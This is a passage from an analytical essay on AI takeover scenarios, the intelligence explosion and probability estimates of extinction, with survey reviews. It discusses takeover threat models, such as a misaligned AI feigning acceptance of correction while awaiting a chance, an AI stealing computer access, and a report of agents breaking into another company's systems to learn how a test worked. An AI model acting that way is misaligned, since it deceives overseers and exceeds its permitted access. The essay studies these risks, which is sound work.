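Narayanan and Kapoor think that relatively few real-world tasks will be like chess, where AI far surpasses people. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, objected that evolution never selected humans for forecasting, so humans are unlikely to be close to the limit of how well it can be done. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that people's abilities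 come largely from their tools, which now include AI, and that good teams with simple software already forecast nearly as well as the available data allow.

They may be right about forecasting and still be wrong about takeover. The AI in MIRI's scenario wins partly through speed and numbers, so it wouldn't need to forecast any single election better than a good team. The limits on adoption also apply mostly to people who follow the rules. A hospital must consider lawsuits and regulators before it lets an AI treat patients, but an AI that steals access to a computer doesn't wait for approval.

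Narayanan and Kapoor think an AI with the wrong goals isn't particularly hard to control. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence against this, but it is weaker evidence that such agents could have kept control of anything important.

Their future could also turn into the one Kulveit and colleagues fear. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, describes an interview in which Narayanan seems to imagine chief executives leaving most or all big decisions to AI. The executives could still overrule it in theory. But if they seldom did, and understood less of its reasoning each year, they might have only formal control.

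### The intelligence explosion

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Many people who expect a sudden takeover think something like this will come first. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes the reasoning. Once AI systems do most AI research, the speed of human researchers no longer limits progress. Each generation of AI helps build the next one sooner, and the leading developer pulls further ahead.

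Accelerating AI progress could turn a short lead into a very large one. If two developers' systems double in ability every three months, a developer who is three months ahead will always have a system twice as good. But if the leader's systems start doubling every month, a three-month lead comes to three doublings, which makes its system eight times as good. An AI could then go from too weak to attempt a takeover to far stronger than humanity before governments had adapted to the previous model. It might need to kill fewer people to win, but people would have had less time to make sure that it cared about them.

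Narayanan and Kapoor don't think self-improvement will lead to superintelligence, because an AI can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. They acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve superintelligence.

Even fully automated research might not cause an explosion, because discoveries tend to get harder to make. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes how these diminishing returns could offset the extra research that better AI can do. Cunningham and eight other economists try to work out which effect is stronger by asking whether AI progress could keep speeding up if developers stopped adding researchers and chips.

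If algorithmic efficiency triples, developers can train an equally capable model with a third of the computing power. Efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so for each doubling of efficiency, developers have needed about twice as much research effort to keep up the pace. Progress can sustain itself only if better AI supplies that extra effort.

To measure how much better AI gets, the economists use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is:

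r × e × c > 1

Here, r is the return to research, which is about 1 because efficiency and effort have grown at the same rate. The variable e is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point, and c is the number of points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7, estimated at 6.5. The condition therefore holds if e is above roughly 0.15, that is, if each point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the condition to hold, switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

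The economists roughly estimate that the actual figure is 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all, but Anthropic staff have since reported that it makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. At that rate, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency would increase research effort by a little less than half, and developers would have to supply the rest.

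Cunningham and colleagues think that even 9 percent is probably too high. People often overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster engineers don't speed up research by the same amount if they still have to wait for chips to run experiments. AI would have had to make research roughly ten times as productive to reach the threshold over those 16 points.

But an average can hide a recent change. If the first 12 points had doubled productivity and the last four had doubled it again, the average would still be 9 percent, but the last four points would have added about 19 percent each. In that case, progress would already be self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues don't claim this has happened, but they think the effect of each point is growing. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of them write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

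### Adoption and AI research in 2026

Outside the AI industry, the evidence from 2026 fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view fairly well. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over the next three, which implies that companies would need about 0.6 percent fewer workers. Executives may be poor forecasters, and an average could hide large losses in a few occupations or among new workers. But a 0.6 percent fall would still leave companies needing almost all of their workers.

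AI companies are adopting AI much faster than hospitals and law firms are. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. AI research has few of the usual obstacles to adoption. The users understand the technology, their employer owns it, and they can often check an improvement by running a test. An intelligence explosion would require only this one industry to change quickly, so slow adoption elsewhere is weak evidence against it.

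Heavy spending doesn't show that AI is making important discoveries, though. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contestants had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, and METR estimated that each further 1 percent took about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. It then gave six AI models the highly optimised program and let them spend up to $10,000, enough to pay people for about four more 1 percent improvements. The AI systems made only small contributions.

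*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to a robot that picks apples from the lower branches. The robot may clear those branches very quickly and still be no help with the rest of the tree. In that case, early gains would be weak evidence of how long progress could continue. But a better model may be able to reach higher branches. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at making research decisions, and by April 2026 the model did better 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025.

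Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to come in spurts, because AI will be better at some parts of research than others. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use 100 units of computing power. If AI makes one step a thousand times more efficient, the total falls only from 200 units to 100.1, and progress stalls until someone improves the other step.

A shortage of computing power could also slow research. According to an estimate the economists cite, OpenAI used about 90 percent of its 2024 research computing power for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. A thousand brilliant AI researchers would still have to share the computing power available for experiments. Some algorithms may also work well only in very large training runs, so inventing them faster would help little until developers had more computing power.

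AI might also get better at designing algorithms without becoming much more useful for other work. Cunningham and colleagues think such narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, with rapid progress in software and mathematics and much slower progress on tasks where success is hard to check. This would delay a takeover if it left AI poor at long-term planning in the real world. But an AI would also need software skills to break into computers, so narrow acceleration could still be dangerous.

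AI could continue to advance quickly even if it never became able to drive its own progress, because developers are still adding chips. World Commerce Review reports that the total computing power for AI has doubled every seven months since 2022.

### How to tell the paths apart early

Economic growth would be a poor guide to whether people are losing control, since they could be getting richer both in the future Narayanan and Kapoor describe and in the early decades of a gradual loss of control. What happens when people disagree with an AI would be more informative. People still have control if companies regularly overrule their systems and governments can withdraw AI from a service where it fails. They have lost some control if everyone agrees that a system is doing harm but nobody can accept the consequences of switching it off.

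| Possible path | Early evidence for it | Evidence that could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual loss of control | Workers' share of income falls far below 60 percent, and people can no longer reverse decisions made by AI. | Rising wages, which might later collapse |
| Rapid change under human control | AI becomes much more capable, while people continue to reject its advice and withdraw it when it fails. | Laws that require human approval, if people approve everything |
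| Intelligence explosion | Each new model speeds up research by more than the threshold, without more staff or chips. | High spending on AI, or a breakthrough in one part of research |

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision and how complicated laws are becoming. AI companies hold most of the evidence on an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how quickly their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Outsiders have almost no data on some of these, so the companies might know long before anyone else that progress had become self-sustaining.

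These measures could all miss a misaligned AI that was waiting for a better chance to take over. It would accept correction and let people withdraw it from a service, so it might look exactly like a normal technology.

### Why a takeover could still come later

Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that people will keep control forever. They write "We do not know" about what might follow the world they describe. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the industrial revolution, who could usefully have prepared for factories but could not have predicted computers.

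A narrow acceleration could also become a broader one. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI that is only trying to score well on a test and discovers how to learn from very little data. This could quickly make AI better at the messy tasks it had been bad at. A similar discovery could restart a spurt that had stalled for years.

Even a small yearly risk of an AI takeover could add up. If the risk were 1 percent every year, the chance of at least one takeover within 50 years would be about 39 percent. If it started at 1 percent and halved every year, the total risk would never reach 2 percent. A safe first decade would therefore be much more valuable if people used it to learn how to control AI than if they just got used to relying on it.

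Adoption could also remove some obstacles to a takeover. A company might have ordinary commercial reasons to let AI run its power stations and to build robots that repair them. Doing so would meet two of RAND's four requirements for extinction, control of physical systems and independence from human maintainers.

By then, an AI might seize power with very little violence, because it would already run most of what mattered and people would be unable to resist. But it would also not need human workers. A late takeover might therefore kill fewer people at the start but leave the survivors more dependent on whether the AI, or someone it wanted to trade with, cared about keeping them alive.

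## What life after such a takeover would be, and whether it counts as a catastrophe

People who survived an AI takeover might live in a sealed shelter, on a protected Earth, or in great comfort under an AI that made every important decision. Each of these would count as sparing humans if most people alive at the time survived. But some philosophers think even the most comfortable of these lives would be a disaster.

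### From confinement to abundance

Bales distinguishes three ways an AI could disempower people. It dominates them if it has illegitimate power over what they do. It incapacitates them if they can no longer build good lives, for example because they can't find shelter or form friendships. It disenfranchises them if they have no influence over the future of civilisation.

Bales imagines humans keeping most of Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. People might live well and govern their own planet, but they would have no say in nearly everything else that happened.

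| Life after the takeover | Everyday conditions | What people could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Confinement in a shelter | Air, food and company, with little freedom | Almost nothing |
| A protected Earth | Perhaps much like today, without technology that could threaten the AI | What happens on Earth, within limits |
| Abundance under an AI ruler | Wealth and medicine far beyond today's | Their private lives, within the AI's rules |

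The physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve possible futures in his book *Life 3.0*. In the "benevolent dictator" future, as *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises it, everybody knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, but most people think this is good. In another, an AI keeps humans as a zookeeper keeps animals.

How an AI treated people could depend on whether it still needed them. Bales thinks it would have most reason to control them while it was strong enough to overpower them but still wanted their labour or feared their resistance. It might simply pay them to work and keep them away from a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do. But an AI with vast, long-term goals might try to get as much work out of people as possible and treat even minor interference as a threat. A much stronger AI would gain little from making people work or guarding against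 their interference.

Vladimir Nesov argues in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that a fully developed superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep people in bad conditions. Animals in factory farms suffer because people want something from them, but the superintelligence would want nothing from people. If it cared enough to keep them at all, Nesov expects it to treat them well, because running a good place to live would take only a fraction of the resources it had set aside for them.

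Soon after the takeover, an AI willing to give up only a trillionth of its resources might not even keep people in their bodies, because doing so would delay its expansion. If it eventually reached a billion trillion stars, the same share would be a billion stars, or one for every eight people alive today. People who got through a harsh first few decades might therefore live much better later on.

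A reader of Nesov's post objected that this outcome is fragile, because people would die out if the AI valued them slightly less, and it would share power with them if it valued them slightly more. But the range in between may be wide. An AI that gave people a thousandth of its resources would give a million times as much as one that gave them a billionth, yet both might keep people alive without power.

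### Hinton's AI mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, wants developers to aim for an AI that looks after people. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’* quotes him telling a conference in August 2025, "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants". The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that he argued there that trying to keep machines permanently subservient won't work. According to Fortune, the only example he can think of where a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

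A baby controls its mother only in some ways. It can get her out of bed at night, but it doesn't choose where the family lives. An AI mother might similarly keep people healthy and happy while making every large decision for them. Most children grow up to be about as capable as their parents, whereas people might never catch up with the AI. If a mother harms her child, relatives or a court can step in, but nobody could do that after a takeover.

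According to SaskToday, Hinton expects most of these AI mothers to choose to stay maternal, since they would care whether people lived. This fits Bostrom's argument that an AI has reason to keep its present goals. Most may not be enough, though, since the caring systems would have to restrain any that stopped caring. And no one has shown how to give a superintelligence a maternal instinct.

### How long people might survive

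Even an AI that wanted to protect people might eventually fail. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a standard formula for the chance that humans are still alive t years after a takeover:

M(t) = e^(−∫₀ᵗ m(s) ds)

m(s) is the yearly risk of extinction at time s, and the integral adds up that risk from the takeover until time t. If the risk stays constant at m, the formula becomes e^(−mt), and humanity survives for 1/m years on average.

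Suppose the risk of human extinction after a takeover is a constant 0.1 percent a year. Humans would then have a 90 percent chance of surviving a century and a 37 percent chance of surviving a millennium, and would last 1,000 years on average. Most people alive at the takeover could live out their lives, but humanity, which has existed for roughly 300,000 years, would probably be gone within a few thousand. Greenblatt's definition of extinction covers the 300 years after a takeover, and the chance that everyone dies in that period would be 26 percent, even if the AI spares everyone at the start.

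Small changes in the yearly risk can matter a great deal over such long periods. These made-up examples all begin with a risk of 0.1 percent or less:

| Yearly risk of extinction | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0% |
| Starts at 0.1% and shrinks by a hundredth of itself each year | 94% | 90% | 90% |
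| Starts at zero and rises by 0.001 percentage points each year | 95% | Less than 1% | 0% |

Growiec and Prettner consider a risk that increases by the same amount every year while consumption grows at a steady rate. Such a risk looks safest for the first century but is by far the worst over a millennium. They imagine an AI that fixed its goals before anyone realised that growth was dangerous. Its industry might slowly poison the air and water, or people might suffer from having no purpose in a world they no longer understood. A human government that noticed the danger could spend more on safety, but this AI would carry on as before.

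Other failures would come suddenly. An AI might value only some of the things people need, and provide the others only because it couldn't yet separate them from the ones it values. Growiec and Prettner point out that people would then be safe only until the AI invented a way to separate them. The AI that values gratitude, for example, would need people only until it could build something else to thank it. An AI might also stop working, perhaps after altering itself to receive unlimited reward without doing anything, and leave behind factories that nobody could run or repair.

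An AI that sincerely wanted to make people better off could also produce terrible results. If it tried to maximise the total welfare of everyone alive, it might create an enormous population whose lives were barely worth living. If it maximised average welfare instead, it might keep the population small, using methods that Growiec and Prettner note could range from birth control to killing people.

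They therefore think an AI would have to keep caring about people and stay willing to correct its idea of what was good for them. Hinton's AI mothers might keep their maternal instinct forever and still harm people if the AIs could never learn that they had misunderstood them.

### Whether survival would preserve humanity's potential

Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which Bales quotes from *Superintelligence*, includes both extinction and other events that "permanently and drastically destroy" the potential of intelligent life from Earth for desirable development. By this standard, a takeover could be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived it in comfort.

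How much people would lose depends partly on whether more resources always make the future better. If they kept the sun and lost the other billion trillion stars, and the value of the future was proportional to the number of stars, they would lose almost as much as if they had died. But the first few resources might matter far more than the rest. In one of the cases that Growiec and Prettner consider, the value of consuming C times the minimum needed to survive is:

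u(C) = 1 − 1/C

One formula values a person's life by how much they consume, with death at zero and an upper limit of 1. People who consume ten times the minimum already reach 90 percent of that limit, and people who consume a hundred times the minimum reach 99 percent. An AI could therefore preserve almost everything this formula measures by keeping people alive in modest comfort. Growiec and Prettner use preferences of this kind to argue that great wealth would not justify a risk of extinction. But because the formula measures only consumption, it gives no value to people's ability to decide anything.

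Whether a takeover counts as a catastrophe also depends on what the AI does with everything it takes. Bostrom's definition concerns the potential of intelligent life from Earth, which could include the AI. Nearly all that potential would be lost if the AI filled the galaxies with paperclips, but much of it might survive, even without humans taking part, if the AI filled them with artificial minds that lived well.

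Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether the definition should refer to lost potential or to lost expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability. The choice matters if an AI might one day return control to humans. Suppose humanity has a 50 percent chance of a wonderful future before the takeover and a 1 percent chance afterwards. That future is still possible, so humanity has arguably kept its potential, but it has lost 98 percent of the expected value from that future. If humanity was almost certain to destroy itself anyway, a takeover might reduce expected value only slightly.

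Bales leaves open whether disempowerment is always bad. He suggests it could depend on whether the AI systems build a morally desirable civilisation, and on whether morality demands as many resources as possible. If AI systems had moral status and greatly outnumbered humans, it might even be fair for them to have more influence. But that would be a reason to share power with them once they existed, not to create them.

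### Whether people could be free under a kind AI

In 1970, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said of computers that had gained control, "If we’re lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) that this would be disastrous however well the computers treated humans.

He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom. In this theory, someone dominates you if they can interfere in your choices without having to take account of your interests as you see them, even if they never interfere. For example, a dog may be free to roam the house, but only for as long as its owner allows it.

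Governments interfere in people's choices too. Pettit thinks this is compatible with freedom if citizens can challenge the government's decisions, make their objections count, and ultimately remove a government that won't listen.

Sparrow argues that people would not be free even under a kind AI that asked them what they wanted and then did it, because they could not stop a superintelligence if its reasons failed to convince them. A guarantee that it would never want to harm them would not be enough, because it could still harm them if it did want to. They would be free only if its design made it impossible for it to want to harm them. But fixing an AI's motives that firmly would also make it more dangerous if it was wrong about what people needed.

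Sparrow expects this dependence on the AI to affect daily life. People might flatter the AI or try to guess what would annoy it, as employees do with an unpredictable boss. Worrying about how it might respond would make it hard for them to plan. Pettit's test of freedom is whether people can look each other in the eye without having to act subservient. People might pass this test if an AI hid its power from them, but their ignorance would not make them any freer.

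Bales mentions that it might help if AI systems that care about people set up institutions to limit what any one AI can do to humans. People would then be safer if one AI turned against them. But they could do nothing if all the AI systems agreed to abolish the limits, so they would still depend on the goodwill of the AI systems as a group.

Sparrow's argument applies to any AI that could overrule humanity, even one that turned out exactly as its developers intended. He concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, people should reconsider whether to do AI research at all. But his argument doesn't show that living at an AI's discretion is as bad as dying, and he accepts that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets.

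### Living people and the distant future

Many people may care more about staying alive than about who controls distant galaxies. Suppose a 60-year-old expects to live another 25 years, but an AI ruler would cure ageing and every disease, leaving her with a 0.1 percent risk of death each year. She would then live another 1,000 years on average. If she cared only about how long she lived, she would prefer a takeover she had a 3 percent chance of surviving, since 3 percent of 1,000 years is 30 years. Such a takeover would probably kill her grandchildren, who had many more years to lose, and could prevent anyone else from ever being born.

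Nesov thinks people will probably survive and may live very well, but will permanently lose almost everything they could have had. This puts him between those who expect extinction and those who would be content with a comfortable life under AI. With only a tiny share of the universe's resources, people could never become as capable as the AI systems in charge. In the very distant future, when usable energy runs short everywhere, a civilisation with so small a share would have to shrink or end sooner.

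He argues that humanity need not hurry and could spend 1,000 years learning to build superintelligence safely. At Ord's rate, that delay would put only about one part in five million of the reachable galaxies out of range.

Waiting could be dangerous for other reasons. At a constant risk of 0.1 percent a year from nuclear war, pathogens and everything else, humanity would have only a 37 percent chance of surviving to the end of the pause. Nesov replies that people cause nearly all such risks, and that a civilisation able to enforce a pause on AI could probably control the other risks too. This is plausible for nuclear weapons, but preventing every small group from making a pathogen might be harder than watching a few large chip factories.

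People alive today would also die during a pause, before AI could extend their lives. Nesov points out that they could choose cryonics, freezing their bodies in the hope that future technology will revive them. He takes its unpopularity as a sign that few people who raise this objection to a pause are serious about it. But people may want to live longer and still doubt that cryonics would work. One reader replied that he didn't expect a revived copy to be him and doubted the freezers would survive a period of upheaval.

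An AI could also preserve humanity without sparing the people alive today. In the same discussion, Nesov describes an AI that lets everyone die and later recreates humanity from genetic data and internet archives, once doing so no longer gets in its way. He counts this as preserving the future of humanity, but it would be no better than extinction for the eight billion people who died.

### Rule by an AI or by a few people

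Humans could also lose power to other humans. Tom Davidson's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, 2025) compares an AI takeover with one in which a person or small group uses AI to take over the world. Davidson leans towards thinking the AI takeover would be less bad.

Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, while AI developers try to reward only good behaviour and can monitor a model much more closely than a society can monitor its members. Davidson also thinks a human ruler would be more likely to act from sadism or revenge. An AI able to take over would be very intelligent, so he expects it to make fewer disastrous mistakes, though a human ruler who followed an AI's advice could avoid them too.

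But the relevant comparison is between the people and AI systems that would actually seize power, and their values may be much worse than average. Suppose the values of humans have an average score of 50, with a standard deviation of 10, and those of AI systems have an average of 60, with a standard deviation of 30. If every person and AI system scoring below 30 tries to seize power, the humans who try have an average score of about 26 and the AI systems about 14. An AI ruler would then have worse values than a human ruler on average, even though AI systems as a whole score higher.

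Davidson thinks this kind of calculation is too pessimistic about AI. Whether an AI seizes power depends more on how much it respects the law and other people's freedom than on what it wants for the world. Developers might fail to teach it that respect and still succeed in giving it mostly good goals. Power also attracts unusually bad people, such as those who are self-obsessed or lack empathy. But some might behave better once they had everything they wanted, because they would gain less by mistreating people.

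Davidson is less confident about AI systems that learn mainly by completing automatically scored tasks. Such a system might learn to value tidy code, or to dislike any sign that a task won't finish on time. It could fill the universe with things nobody would want, even without being cruel. He wrote his essay in early 2025, when he could describe existing models as humble, cooperative and kind. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's systems to learn how a test worked, which makes that description harder to accept without qualification.

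His comparison doesn't make an AI takeover acceptable. A human dictator would eventually die unless technology prevented it, and might have successors whom people could influence or overthrow. It would be better to avoid both kinds of takeover, but governments that try to prevent one could make the other more likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that if the United States and China race to keep each other from dominating the world, an AI that neither controls might rule both.

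## How the probabilities are argued and estimated

A single probability that AI will kill everyone combines several guesses. If T is an AI takeover and E is extinction caused by AI:

P(E) = P(T) × P(E given T) + P(E without T)

The last term covers cases such as terrorists using AI to design a pathogen. Two people who ignore that term might both put the probability of extinction at 10 percent and still have very different views of takeover. One might think a takeover is 11 percent likely and would nearly always kill everyone. The other might think it is 40 percent likely and would kill everyone one time in four, leaving survivors the rest of the time.

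### Rebuilding Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research are about P(E given T), the chance of extinction once a takeover has happened. He gives a 15 percent chance that industrial expansion would kill everyone and a 4 percent chance that an AI would do so because it wanted people dead or drastically altered. If expansion doesn't cause extinction, he gives a 5 percent chance that the seizure of power does. Humanity survives only if it escapes all three, so if they are independent, the chance of extinction is:

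1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) ≈ 0.22

Greenblatt gives a total of about 25 percent. The three causes might also tend to occur in the same takeovers, which would lower the total, but not below 15 percent. Because the inputs are guesses, neither difference matters much.

He expects about 35 percent of people to die in takeovers that don't end in extinction, and his other numbers give roughly the same figure. In those cases, expansion kills about 16 percent of people on average and the seizure of power about 21 percent. Harmful wishes about humans might add 3 percent. Multiplying the survival rates (0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97) leaves 64 percent alive, so 36 percent die. Across all takeovers, expected fatalities are about 50 percent, whether the chance of extinction is 22 or 25 percent. About half of those deaths occur in takeovers that leave survivors.

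Greenblatt's estimate depends far more on whether the AI would have an effective motive to keep people alive than on any other input. He gives an 85 percent chance that it would have at least a slight motive, either because it cared about people or because someone else would reward it for keeping them alive. He gives a 20 percent chance that such a motive would fail to protect them, so the chance that it exists and works is 0.85 × 0.80, or 68 percent.

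A reader who commented on the notes accepted the reasoning but put the chance of such a motive at no more than 10 to 15 percent. Even at 15 percent, the chance that it exists and works is 0.15 × 0.80, or 12 percent. The reader's estimates for each source of the motive add up to only 7 to 12 percent: 1 percent for preferences from training, 1 percent for trade with humans in other branches of reality, and 5 to 10 percent for aliens.

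Greenblatt doesn't explain exactly how he gets from the motive to a 15 percent chance of extinction from industrial expansion. But 15 percent is also the chance he gives to an AI with no motive at all. Suppose, then, that expansion kills everyone when there is no motive, and leaves some survivors when there is a motive but it fails. With his other numbers unchanged, the results would be:

| Chance of at least a slight motive | Chance that it exists and works | Chance of extinction from all causes |
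|---|---|---|
| 85% (Greenblatt) | 68% | 22% |
| 50% | 40% | 54% |
| 15% (the reader's upper limit) | 12% | 86% |

Changing this guess alone would turn a view in which extinction is fairly unlikely into one close to MIRI's. Yet Greenblatt argues for it only briefly, and writes that he ran out of time to discuss his reasons. If an AI's own kindness gave it enough motive to spare humans in half of all takeovers, aliens and acausal trade would have to supply the motive in 70 percent of the rest to bring the total to 85 percent, which is a lot to expect from them.

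### Levin's 89 percent

Levin gives a 29 percent chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions. He gives an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent. If the middle outcome kills half of humanity on average, the expected death toll is about 33 percent of humanity.

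But Levin puts expected fatalities, conditional on takeover, at around 89 percent. Dividing the 33 percent by 37 percent, the combined chance of his two deadlier outcomes, gives that number. This calculation leaves out every future in which fewer than 1 percent of people die.

Many of those futures are probably ones in which humans keep control, and Levin would be right to leave them out. But they would also include any takeover that killed almost nobody. If such takeovers made up 10 of the 63 percentage points, expected fatalities conditional on takeover would be 33 ÷ 47, or 70 percent. If they made up 37 points, the figure would be 45 percent, lower than Greenblatt's. Because Levin's 89 percent is calculated only from deadly takeovers, it isn't evidence that takeovers are deadly.

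### Christiano, Yudkowsky and Soares

In the discussion beneath *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano gives a takeover involving billions of deaths "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". Billions of deaths could still leave most people alive, so his estimate isn't a probability of extinction.

Another participant does estimate mass death and extinction separately, giving a 50 percent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people and a two-thirds chance that, if it did, it would kill everyone. Together, these estimates imply a one-in-three chance that a takeover would cause extinction. In a later edit, the participant wrote that both outcomes now seemed notably less likely.

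Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain that everyone will die if someone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques. Unlike estimates that assume a takeover, their claim covers both the takeover and what follows it. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* describes Yudkowsky as unwilling to give a polite percentage.

Soares doesn't claim high confidence that humans won't get a small future, perhaps in an alien zoo or on an asteroid that the AI has turned into a computer. But he thinks people are unlikely to simply live on in the solar system with limited technology. He counts most of the stranger futures as death because they begin with everyone's body being destroyed.

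Shulman objected that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so telling them they will almost certainly die could mislead them if it isn't true. He compared it to climate activists falsely claiming that missing the next emissions target would soon kill everyone. Soares denied that he was misleading anyone and said he expected death in the ordinary sense.

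Greenblatt and Christiano both think the exact estimate should have little effect on what people do. Greenblatt says moving from 25 to 90 percent expected fatalities probably shouldn't change anyone's actions much. Christiano considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10, 50 or 90 percent. Their view makes sense for someone deciding whether to prevent a takeover, but the estimate matters more to someone comparing a takeover with another danger, such as a nuclear war that might kill half of humanity.

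### What the surveys asked

The best-known survey of AI researchers, run by AI Impacts, asks how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered this question in 2023. Their median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent.

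These answers don't show how many researchers expected extinction. One person might give extinction 9 percent and permanent disempowerment 1 percent, while another gives the reverse. Both would answer 10 percent for the two combined, although the second thinks humans are much more likely to survive disempowered than to go extinct.

News reports have often missed this. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a run of January 2024 headlines saying that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. IFLScience called the 5 percent a mean, but the mean was more than three times as high.

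AI Impacts asked researchers the question again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the median had risen to 10 percent and the mean to 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of the researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance and 26 percent gave at least a 25 percent chance. Portfolio warns that the question covers disempowerment as well as extinction. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), however, Aaron Scher of MIRI describes the median view as a roughly 10 percent chance that AI "kills us all", which wrongly treats the whole figure as the chance of extinction. The median could have doubled since 2023 entirely because researchers became more worried about disempowerment, without becoming more worried about extinction.

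The survey has other limits. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580. A response rate of 10 percent doesn't prove that the results are biased, but nobody knows how the other 90 percent would have answered. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, since AI Impacts found participants through published papers and those companies now publish less. The answers also predate the events of 2025 and 2026. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader argues that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the survey's methods are.

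The wording of a question can also change the results. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the published paper on the 2023 survey, reports that 38 to 51 percent of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Wording had a much larger effect on timing. In the latest survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which there was an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked instead about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain except by the wording. If researchers can be this inconsistent about their own field, their answers about the end of humanity may be no more consistent.

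Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean answer of 50.5 percent to a similar question before the event began, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. People worried about AI were probably more likely to attend. The organisers had also changed the question slightly and asked people to choose from ranges. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists selection and wording among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

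SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults that covered loss of control and extinction separately. Of those surveyed, 63 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, and 53 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. So at least one respondent in ten thought loss of control at least somewhat likely but didn't think the same of extinction. Respondents didn't give probabilities, though, and some people may call a 10 percent chance "somewhat likely".

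Other recent surveys ask about events that are easy to confuse with extinction:

- Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports on a Swedish newspaper's survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts. It defined humanity's downfall as extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors gave it 60 to 80 percent, others thought it unlikely, and a third group thought too little was known to give a number.
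- According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers in October 2026 whether self-improving AI could pose a "major risk" to humanity within five years. About 30 percent found this very plausible and 33 percent somewhat plausible. A major risk could mean almost anything, and a plausible risk might still have a low probability.
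- *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks. Without new safety measures, they gave 18 of these more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2030. But a catastrophe could be a million deaths, about one person in 8,000, or a financial loss of $100 billion in which nobody died.

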